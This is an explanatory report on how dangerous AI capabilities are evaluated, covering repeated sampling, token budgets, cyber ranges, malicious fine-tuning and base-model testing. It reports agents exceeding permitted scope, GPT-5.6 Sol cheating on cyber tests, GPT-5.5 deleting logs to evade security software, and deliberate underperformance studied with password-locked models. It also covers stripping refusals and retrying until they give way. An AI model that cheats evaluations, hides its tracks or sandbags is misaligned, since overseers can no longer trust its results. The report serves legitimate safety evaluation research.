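AISI illustrates why budgets matter with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker could instead spend the 50 million tokens on 25 attempts of 2 million each. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, at least one of the 25 attempts would succeed 72% of the time, so the short attempts would be better. But if the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, 25 attempts would still solve only 5% of the tasks, and the long attempt would be better.

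McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on five benchmarks, none of them for cyber. They either gave a fixed total budget to one attempt or divided it equally among ten and counted the best result. The table shows average scores for six models at the largest budget tested. The first column gives the earlier gain from extending a single attempt beyond the usual published budget.

| Benchmark | Gain from a longer attempt | One attempt with the whole budget | Ten attempts sharing the budget |
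|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 62.5 | 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 11.9 | 41.7 | 60.6 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 0.3 | 50.1 | 78.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 0.3 | 67.3 | 70.1 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 65.7 | 72.0 |

Ten attempts did better than one on every benchmark, but the gains were large only on the two sets of questions that models answer without tools. On the other three, splitting the token budget helped only near the largest totals, because shorter attempts often ended before the model had made enough progress. On TerminalBench, the most similar of the five to a cyberattack, ten attempts beat one only when the total reached 5 to 10 million tokens.

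Newer models also gained less from dividing the budget on all five benchmarks, partly because they solved more tasks on the first attempt. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but that test had only 12 problems, so the reversal could easily be chance.

The comparison understates the effect of repetition, because a single long attempt already includes repeated tries. In these tests a model could submit up to 999 answers within one attempt, so a pass@1 score does not show how it would perform with only one chance to answer. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

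On HealthBench, the benefit of repeated attempts depends heavily on the verifier. The score levelled off as attempts grew longer, but rose from 50.1 to 78.4 when the same budget covered ten attempts. To get the higher score in practice, someone would have to recognise the best of the ten answers, and a patient or novice has no physician's rubric. Even within a single attempt, models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored the first or last answer instead of the best, scores fell on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench. In a small pilot, another language model could pick out good answers on some benchmarks, which would make repeated attempts more useful to someone without expertise.

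For cyber tasks, AISI's results don't fully settle whether to give models longer attempts or more of them. A model that fails five times within 10 million tokens could still have a success rate of up to 45% at that length, so some of the 8% of tasks might also have yielded to more attempts of the same size. The results on The Last Ones favor longer attempts more clearly. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use as much compute as one run of 100 million, but they would almost certainly all have failed, since no model finished with less than 30 million. Evaluators therefore have to specify a token budget along with a sampling budget, just as PASS@(k,T) pairs the sampling budget with a number of turns.

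Irregular proposes a measure to help set the length of each attempt: cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that, on difficult challenges, cost per success first fell as the limit on each attempt rose, because more attempts had time to finish. It then rose because the extra tokens went to attempts that had already gone wrong. For an attacker who can restart freely, the limit with the lowest cost per success is also the best point to abandon an attempt and start again.

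### Repeated runs on The Last Ones

AISI usually runs The Last Ones ten times per model, with up to 100 million tokens per run, so it can compare whether a model can ever succeed with how often it does. In 2026, these two measures led to different conclusions about several models.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in AISI's initial tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. AISI's later report lists 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the range once in 10 runs, while the best models did so 6 and 7 times.

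The table shows how much ten runs can establish. The middle column gives the true success rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence. The last column gives the chance that an evaluator who made only five of the ten runs, picked at random, would have seen at least one success.

| Completions in 10 runs | Compatible success rates | Chance of a success in five of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Kimi K3) | 0.3% to 45% | 50% |
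| 2 (GPT-5.5, initial result) | 3% to 56% | 78% |
| 3 (GPT-5.5, later result) | 7% to 65% | 92% |
| 6 (newer Mythos Preview) | 26% to 88% | 100% |

All of these models would meet a threshold that required completing the range in at least one run, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 would miss one that required success in half of the runs. A developer who had tested Kimi K3 five times would have had an even chance of concluding that it could not complete the range.

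Average progress would also have hidden the result. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, so CAISI placed it significantly below them. But CAISI concluded from its one success that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, given initial access. CAISI also notes that the range has a planted route to the target, no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

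Some evaluators already report whether a model ever succeeds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once on 19 of 197 challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber suite and on 7 of 11 longer scenarios. More attempts can raise such a count but not lower it, so two counts are comparable only if they come from the same number of attempts.

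Money is unlikely to limit an attacker to one run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far. The attacker may be limited more by how many attempts a real target allows. A failed attempt against one well-monitored company may alert its defenders, in which case the single-run success rate is the relevant figure. An attacker who doesn't care which company he breaks into can treat each one as a fresh attempt. At a 10% success rate per attempt, he would break into about ten of a hundred networks as weak as The Last Ones.

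The difference between the two questions can also disappear quickly as models improve. Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has stronger security controls and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, with cyber safeguards switched off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. Counting successes over many runs adds nothing for a model this reliable. It is most useful while a model succeeds only occasionally, because it can then give early warning of what the next model may do routinely.

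Each extra run also gives an agent another chance to act outside the test's permitted scope. Agents did so in several cyber tests in 2026, including in 10 of the 122 runs described in AISI's *Incident Report*.

### Repeated sampling against other uses of the same compute

An attacker can use spare compute for more than independent attempts. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared five ways to use it, with an open 32-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to write code and follow instructions. The main test was 36 tasks from a hacking competition for high school students. The attacker had eight hours of computing time on one high-end processor, for a total cost of less than $36, and no help from people or stronger models.

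One of the five methods gave the model more attempts, and another gave it more rounds of interaction within each attempt. In a third, the model read its latest failed attempt and rewrote its instructions before trying again. The other two were applied before the attack. One trained the model on its own successes at similar tasks, and the other had it redesign the software that guided its work.

The model solved 58% of the tasks with a single attempt and the standard setup. Within the eight hours, the attacker could raise this by more than 40% in relative terms, to over 81% of the tasks. Part of the gain comes from counting any success among several attempts, while the baseline counts only one attempt. This comparison is fair for hacking tasks if the attacker can start again after each failure, because the attacker can tell at once from the flag whether an attempt worked.

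Rewriting the instructions after each failure worked better than plain repeated sampling. Each attempt then draws on what went wrong before, so the attempts are not independent and the usual formula for pass@k does not apply. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k scores based on independent attempts do not capture the full threat. Pass@10 measures what an attacker could do with ten independent attempts, and an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

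More attempts and more rounds both raised scores substantially, though the gains shrank as the numbers grew. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase both until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped. Extra rounds helped less when the model got stuck repeating the same command, which a fresh attempt can fix.

They also separated targets that an attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on his own computer, from targets that keep a record of his actions, such as a login page that locks an account after several failures. For the second kind they allowed only one attempt, which rules out both repeated sampling and rewriting the instructions after a failure. The attacker could still allow more rounds within that attempt or prepare in advance, but preparation takes a lot of compute, and a small budget brought larger gains against targets that he could reset.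 Reporting pass@100 is therefore realistic for finding flaws in downloaded software, but for an attack on a live network it assumes repeated attempts that the target may not permit.

The study is small, and its model is far weaker than current ones. The percentage gain is unlikely to carry over to current models, particularly because newer models in AISI's comparison gained less from extra attempts.

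### No base models among the tests

None of these hazard tests used a base model. AISI, CAISI, Irregular, and Wei and colleagues all tested models trained to follow instructions and use tools, often with the developer's safeguards switched off. Jones and colleagues included base models in their work on chemical and biological substances, but they measured how likely certain harmful text was across many requests, not whether a model could complete a hazardous task.

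The results therefore support the later premises of the argument much more than the earlier ones. In cyber tests, attackers can afford repeated attempts and can usually recognise success, and a single attempt can miss an ability that ten would reveal. These findings concern models that people can already use, so they don't show whether a base model's rare successes predict what its trained version will do on a hazardous task. An evaluator could test that by repeating the comparison from the mathematics studies on hazardous tasks, with the same tools and token budget for both versions.

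Such a comparison would also need to separate refusals from failed attempts. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused narrow cyber tasks and that a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

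## Fine-tuning compared with sampling as a test of a base model

An evaluator who samples a base model a thousand times is trying to predict what it could do after further training. A more direct method is to remove the model's refusals, train it on the dangerous task, and score the result. Developers have done this for real hazards, whereas the comparisons of base and trained models over many attempts come almost entirely from mathematics, programming, search and puzzles.

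### Training gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible

OpenAI tried this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call the method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a seven-figure budget for computing time, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker by training the larger of the two models with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system.

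The researchers first gave the model a short extra stage of training that rewarded compliance. This brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they also trained the model to answer specialist questions using a web browser. For cyber, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges and held back a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

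Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model had stopped refusing and could now browse. On one set of long written questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Cyber scores barely changed. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of five practice networks without hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks and had already had extensive training in using tools, so there was probably little capability left to elicit.

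Overall, the fine-tuned model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability threshold. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that threshold in biology or cyber even after this training. Both models are now well behind the frontier.

Wallace and colleagues also tried repeated sampling. They fitted a curve to the model's pass@k scores and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. If that extrapolation holds, repeated attempts would have revealed more cyber ability than fine-tuning did. Like Wei and colleagues, they considered this many attempts more realistic against downloaded code than against a live system. On a multiple-choice biology test, taking the model's most common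 answer from many attempts at each question did not improve the score.

The experiment began with a nearly finished model, much like the one attackers would download, so it fits the threat from published weights. However, it did not test whether the base model's pass@k would have predicted the outcome. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that they may have missed some of the model's abilities. Their training sets were small, their tools were simple, and they did not try further pretraining to restore the hazardous biology text that OpenAI had filtered out.

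### Recovering abilities known to be there

To find out how often fine-tuning misses an ability, researchers need a model whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, training each one to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

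On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Good demonstrations from one area of mathematics also unlocked performance in the others. When trained on poor demonstrations from a weaker model, the locked model came to outperform that weaker model but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it saw.

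Training on rewards alone was less reliable. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than the ones they tested, which they had deliberately trained to a high level before hiding.

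In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) addressed the harder case, in which a model has the parts of an ability but has never put them together. Qu taught three small models two simple operations on strings of digits. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but never solved a problem that combined them, in 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Reinforcement learning then helped only one of the three. When Qu first trained the models on 100 worked examples of combined problems, pass@1 rose to about 5% for two models and 55% for the third. The same reinforcement learning then raised it to between 31% and 98%.

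A base model's score of zero is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve by fine-tuning it on a hundred good examples. Evaluators also cannot safely infer success on a whole task from success on each step. The main practical limit on fine-tuning is the supply of demonstrations, which may not exist for a dangerous task that no expert has completed. In that case, repeated sampling can help by producing a few successes to train on.

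### When a test result bounds a risk

Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluations can only give lower bounds on ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how dangerous a model's performance could be in a particular deployment. The bound is only as reliable as the evaluator's assumptions, which the essay works out.

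If a red team is at least as capable as the people who might misuse a model, its results bound what those people could do with it. The evaluator therefore has to compare the two groups' skills and labour. A hundred full-time contractors would probably outmatch any likely group of lone terrorists. But no team can stand in for the whole research community, which keeps publishing better ways to train and equip models. A developer who keeps the weights secure can repeat the tests as methods improve, and respond if the model becomes more dangerous. Nobody can recall published weights, so the gpt-oss result bounds what attackers could do with the methods of 2025, and that bound weakens as methods improve.

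*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says it is unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst case for models that outsiders can modify. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) nevertheless treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before a developer publishes weights.

Redwood Research compares two ways to draw out a model's ability: prompting a helpful-only version, and training the model for the specific task. The first is convenient because the same helpful-only model can be used to test for every hazard. But it gives an upper bound only if the helpful-only training has removed everything that lowers scores. The model may still be reluctant to cause harm, or may approach a problem as a person would even when a better method exists. A trained model might also underperform on purpose.

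Task-specific training can remove more of these obstacles, but it has its own weaknesses. Demonstrations are expensive, and a handful may not be enough. The people who write them or grade the model's attempts may be less capable than the model, and the model's best strategy may be one that no person would think to demonstrate.

The evaluator also has to decide how closely the training tasks should resemble the test. Training on tasks that are too similar may teach the model a new skill, while training on tasks that are too different may not remove whatever kept it from showing a skill it already had. When the weights will be public, it hardly matters whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, since an attacker can do either. For a closed model whose users can only send it prompts, a newly taught ability would make the test overstate the risk.

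### The case for testing base models

Testing the base model avoids some of these problems. The base model has no trained refusals to remove, and reinforcement learning has not yet made its rare successes less frequent. Evaluators can also test it before the developer pays for post-training. An early warning could lead the developer to tighten security or prepare safeguards before a more dangerous version exists.

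An evaluator could get a warning as early from fine-tuning the base model as from repeated sampling, but fine-tuning requires a training run and suitable data for each hazard. Repeated sampling requires only the tasks, a verifier and enough compute, though its value as a warning depends on how well a base model's pass@k predicts what the model will do after training.

### How well base pass@k forecasts the trained model

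Theory suggests that pass@k can partly predict whether post-training will succeed. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that post-training can succeed if and only if the pretrained model already gives enough probability to good answers. Pass@k at a large k roughly measures that probability.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested the relationship on true base models in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved at different points in pretraining. Copies with a higher pass@k on mathematics before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards.

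The strongest correlations come from Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned many copies of two models on different sets of worked solutions, then gave all the copies of each model the same reinforcement learning. They tested which measure best predicted the final ranking of the copies by pass@1. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure predicted the order perfectly.

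| Model and what differed between copies | Correlation with earlier pass@1 | Correlation with earlier pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, amount of fine-tuning | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, amount of fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, choice of examples | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B, choice of examples | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 was clearly the better guide, which supports sampling more than once. However, these models had learned to follow instructions before the experiment began. Kang and colleagues also compared copies of the same model by their average score on seven mathematics benchmarks, whereas an evaluator of dangerous capabilities usually wants to know whether one particular model will become able to do one particular thing.

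Forecasts for individual tasks are much weaker. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, Duan (2026) collected 18 training runs that started from one of two small models, and looked at problems that the starting model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts. Largely the same problems improved across independent runs from the same starting model, so there was a real pattern to predict. A perfect forecast would have had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the average improvement. The starting model's success rate had a correlation of only 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other, or about 4% and 10% of the predictable variation.

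The weakness is partly due to the study's narrow range of success rates, since Duan left out problems that the starting model never solved or often solved. The final success rate, which matters more for a danger threshold than the size of the improvement, was also easier to predict. The best available forecasts explained more than half of its predictable variation. But the best predictor of how a new run would change a model was an earlier run on the same model by a different group. This suggests that an evaluator may learn more from one inexpensive training run than from extra sampling of the base model.

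A forecast used as a warning must above all avoid false reassurance. In the string experiment, Qu tested 18 versions of the three models, with different amounts of preparation. Nine solved no problems in 64 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, eight of those nine still solved nothing, but the other had a pass@1 of 48%.

Before training, the ninth model had succeeded only on training problems, solving six of 2,000 within 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts. At that rate, 9,600 attempts on the test problems would produce no successes about 64% of the time. Training could still build on those few successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) likewise reports mathematics problems that a base model failed 256 times and its trained version later solved, although after longer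 training the model could no longer solve some of them.

### Is reinforcement learning worth 400 attempts?

In Yue and colleagues' experiments, base models usually overtook their RLVR-trained versions after tens to a few hundred attempts. Some commentators concluded that RLVR is equivalent to roughly "pass@400", meaning that it cannot make a model reliable at anything its base model fails to do in about 400 attempts.

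Where the two curves cross, both models have the same pass@k. A model's pass@1 cannot be higher than its pass@k, so the trained model's single-attempt score is at most the base model's score at the crossing point. This limit can serve as a forecast for longer or better training only if the curves would still cross at about the same place.

Some evidence supports that assumption. The crossing point moved little between the training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models trained by reinforcement learning with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Problems that the starting model failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points to the gain in pass@1, after subtracting the reverse cases. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from problems that the starting model had solved at least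 once in eight attempts. But all 20 starting models had already learned to reason at length, so the result applies to a late stage of training.

Qu's results suggest the opposite. Nine of the 18 versions had some success before reinforcement learning, and all nine had a higher pass@1 afterwards than their pass@64 before. One version had a pass@64 of 2% before and a pass@1 of 23% afterwards. This is consistent with the mathematics of reweighting, which implies that a base model's pass@k, for any fixed k, is not an upper limit on its pass@1 after reinforcement learning.

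The number of base-model attempts needed to match one attempt by the trained model also depends on what counts as one task. Suppose a base model solves a problem half the time and its trained version solves it 99% of the time. Seven base attempts then match one trained attempt. If a task consists of ten such problems and every answer must be right, the base model succeeds once in 1,024 attempts and the trained model 90% of the time. Matching one trained attempt now takes about 2,400 base attempts, with the same training and the same individual problems. A figure of 400 from competition mathematics therefore cannot serve as a general rule for cyberattacks with dozens of steps.

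### Why base models are awkward to test

A base model may fail a test because it does not behave like an assistant. Bansal and colleagues had to put eight worked examples in each prompt for their base models, which could not reliably follow instructions to answer a question. The trained versions needed no examples. In Duan's study, one of the starting models often stopped without giving a final answer in the required form. Duan therefore set aside 146 of 395 problems, since improvement on them might only reflect better formatting.

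Limits on answer length cause a similar problem, because an evaluator who sets a tight limit could easily conclude that a model can't solve a problem when it only needs a longer answer. Yang found that when models had only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens per answer, 82% of the change from training came from how often they finished within the limit. On one group of problems where training had helped at the 4,000-token limit, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

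Worked examples can fix many formatting failures, but they may also change what the test measures. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having an ability only if a reasonable prompt, one that does not itself supply the ability, brings it out. If the prompt contains a French–English dictionary, for instance, a correct translation does not show that the model knows French. Likewise, worked examples for a hazardous task can show the output format without invalidating the result, but they give away part of the answer if they reveal the method. Tool use is harder still, because a few examples in a prompt may not teach a base model to run commands and react to the results over a long task.

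The meaning of "base model" also varies. Developers now include many worked solutions and other reasoning data in pretraining. When Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of such text to a 50-billion-token mix, reinforcement learning improved the resulting model more than it improved a model four times as large trained without the extra text. Other researchers have used reinforcement learning during pretraining. Many papers also use "base" for whatever model a training run started from. All the base models in Yang's study, and one of the two in Duan's, had already been trained on other models' reasoning or in a similar way. Two developers who each report a base model's pass@100 may therefore have tested models at quite different stages of training.

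### Who could use each version

Each version represents a different group of potential attackers. The table assumes that evaluators use the same tasks and tools for all three.

| Version tested | Who could use it | What the score bounds | What the test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model at pass@k | The developer, and outsiders only if someone publishes or steals the base weights | A lower bound on what training could bring out; an upper bound only for pure reweighting by a factor of up to k | Many attempts per task, a reliable verifier and careful prompts, but no training |
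| Helpful-only model | The developer and approved testers, and outsiders who remove refusals from weights they hold | What people could do if they got past the refusals but did not train the model further, provided nothing else holds its scores down | One extra stage of training, which serves for every hazard |
| Model fine-tuned for the task | Anyone with the weights and enough skill, data and compute | What attackers could do if they were no more capable than the testers and used current methods | A training run and specialist data for each hazard |

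Evaluators can also use a helpful-only model to represent a public service whose users sometimes get past its refusals, even though those users never obtain the weights. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through such a service, which makes the third row closer to ordinary misuse. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users of a model with published weights will lack the skill or incentive to remove its safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers may do so and may also train the model for harmful uses.

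A thief who obtained both the base and finished weights would usually have little reason to choose the base model. The finished model already follows instructions and uses tools, and removing its refusals takes far less work than repeating its post-training. The base model would be the better starting point mainly if post-training had destroyed an ability the thief wanted, or if the theft happened before post-training was complete.

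## What developers, government evaluators and rules now specify

Current evaluation reports mix several scoring rules. One test may count a success in any of 16 attempts as a pass, while another averages the results of three attempts. OpenAI's system cards show which rules the company uses and sometimes why.

### Which versions evaluators test

Most tests use a finished or nearly finished model. According to *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI ran the cyber tests for an August update on near-final checkpoints, copies of the model saved shortly before training ended. It added no training meant to improve cyber skills after that.

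OpenAI also tests a helpful-only version of its models for its highest biology threshold, because it trains its released models to refuse many of the relevant requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores for both versions on three new tests. The helpful-only version was slightly better at predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42) and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves, but worse at predicting the effects of mutations in a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). Both versions scored well below OpenAI's indicative thresholds, the scores it treats as warning signs, so refusals were probably not the main reason for the low scores.

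Outside evaluators often get model versions the public never sees. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from a nonprofit that studies biological risk, covers several variants of one checkpoint with different safeguards, including an unreleased variant with no biological safeguards. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

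None of these tests evaluated a base model, though in OpenAI's tests of AI research ability, the tested model has to train small open base models.

Evaluators must also decide how to score refusals. On a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly. OpenAI counts refusals as successes to get a cautious upper figure, which raised the score to 90%. SecureBio excludes refused questions, which would give a score of about 86%. Both adjusted scores exceed the indicative threshold of 80%, but the model falls below it if refusals count as wrong answers.

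### How evaluators count attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) argues that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI tests each skill separately and scores the tests differently.

OpenAI made 16 attempts at each professional-level hacking challenge and reported pass@12. On its practice networks, a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds. For flaws in web applications, OpenAI averages the success rate over three attempts, partly because defenders watch for repeated attempts. This matches the difference between attacking a copy of the software, where an attacker can retry unnoticed, and attacking a live system that records failures.

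Small differences in how these rules count attempts can change the score. OpenAI took the pass@12 score "over the best set of rollouts". If that means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a success on any of the 16 counts, and the score is really pass@16. For a challenge that the model solves on 5% of attempts, pass@12 is 46% and pass@16 is 56%.

The result of 16 attempts also depends partly on chance. A model that fails a scenario 16 times could still have a success rate of up to 17%, at 95% confidence. In OpenAI's results for a scenario that requires getting past a firewall, GPT-5.3 Codex passed, GPT-5.4 failed, GPT-5.5 passed and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The models may really differ, but if all four had the same 4% success rate, each would still have about a 50% chance of passing.

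A rule that accepts any success also needs a sound verifier. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12% of samples in AISI's cyber tests. If cheating were spread evenly across tasks, 87% of 16-attempt tests would include at least one such attempt, though it was not quite even because one impossible task drew a lot of it. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model succeeded. In one scenario on OpenAI's practice networks, GPT-5.5 had to evade security software. The software detected it, but the model then found a way to delete the logs, and OpenAI accepted this as a pass with a note.

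Some newer tests report both the number of attempts and the amount of text generated. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what 262 compiled programs do without seeing their source code. OpenAI reports pass@1 and pass@4 for it, and the pass@4 token count covers all four attempts, so readers can see how many tokens the extra attempts used. At pass@4, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks with about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7%.

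The table compares scoring rules for tests that OpenAI and two outside evaluators ran in 2026.

| Evaluator and test | Version tested | Attempts and scoring | Limit on each attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking challenges (GPT-5.4) | Not stated | 16 attempts, reported as pass@12 | Not stated |
| OpenAI, web application flaws (GPT-5.6, August) | Near-final checkpoint | Average of 3 attempts | Maximum reasoning effort |
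| OpenAI, practice networks (GPT-5.6, August) | Near-final checkpoint | Any success in 16 attempts | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI, protein binding (GPT-5.6, August) | August model | pass@4 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| OpenAI, DNA design (GPT-5.6, August) | August model | pass@1 | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Irregular, long attack scenarios (GPT-5.4) | Near-final checkpoint | Average success and number solved at least once; attempts per scenario not stated | 1,000 turns |
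| AISI, The Last Ones (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Early-access version | Completions in 10 runs | Usually 100 million tokens |

CAISI, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), scored Kimi K3 in the same way as AISI.

OpenAI's written cyber thresholds don't mention attempts or tokens. The High level, for example, covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI sets the number of attempts separately for each test and uses its judgement to relate the results to the threshold. The scoring rule matters most for tests that inform a threshold, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separately from tests it calls informational.

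OpenAI reports one safety measure as a function of repeated attempts. It tests resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, by giving a simulated attacker n attempts. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all n, so the attacker's success rate is pass@n. A developer that accepts that attackers will retry against its safeguards has little reason to assume they will try the task itself only once, at least where a failed attempt has no consequences for them.

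### A case where the scoring rule changes the reading

Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios that require planning and recovery from setbacks. OpenAI's cards report the average success rate and the number of scenarios each model solved at least once. The last column below is calculated from these figures on the assumption that every scenario counts equally.

| Model and release date | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Average success rate on solved scenarios |
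|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | 11% | 5 of 11 (45%) | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 28% | 7 of 11 (64%) | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 59% | 9 of 10 (90%) | 66% |

GPT-5.4 was weak at these attacks by the average, but it could carry out nearly half of them by the count. If a developer had set a trigger at 40%, GPT-5.4 would have reached it in March by the count, but no model in the table would have reached it by the average until GPT-6 Astra that September.

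The count gave an earlier warning, which was accurate in this case because later models became much more reliable. Three models from one company are not enough to show that this always happens. The count also depends on the number of attempts per scenario, which OpenAI's summaries leave out, and the September suite had ten scenarios instead of eleven.

Irregular's other figures show that such counts can change between reports, even for the same model. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 19 of 197 challenges in the FrontierCyber suite, or 10%. In September, its comparison figure for Sol was 34 of 226, or 15%. A change in the challenges, the number of attempts or the tools could explain the difference. Comparing Astra's September score with Sol's July score would overstate the improvement.

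In an older example, Google DeepMind first scored its only test of AI research ability on single attempts and got about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Anthropic once planned to use a similar rule, counting an AI research task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It expected that developers could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. This reasoning is close to the argument for scoring base models at pass@k, but Anthropic applied it to a finished model. In its 2025 reports, however, Anthropic gave models only one attempt at such tasks.

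Allowing more attempts can also make a threshold meaningless. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which of them would bind to a target. Only one would, but the test was not meant to reveal that. The indicative threshold was 30% at pass@4, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5% in August. OpenAI later noticed that some unfinished models had inferred the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test software. A model that used this information to pick one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, so its pass@4 would be 59%, nearly twice the threshold, without any knowledge of biology. OpenAI has since retired the test.

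### The criticism that reports do not support their conclusions

Since 2025, critics have argued that developers publish scores without explaining why they show a model is safe. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, yet the company placed it below the High threshold and did not say what result would have changed that decision. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological and chemical capabilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages of making a weapon. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison.

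DeepMind's word "consistently" in effect sets a scoring rule. A model that helps with a key stage one time in ten does not help consistently, but it would pass a test that counted any success in 20 attempts about 88% of the time. However, a novice often could not tell which answer was helpful, so scoring single attempts may be right here. The critics object that DeepMind did not make this argument.

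A related complaint is that companies do not try hard enough to draw out what their models can do. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic replied that the scores were not directly comparable. If so, readers cannot tell how much of the gap comes from weaker elicitation.

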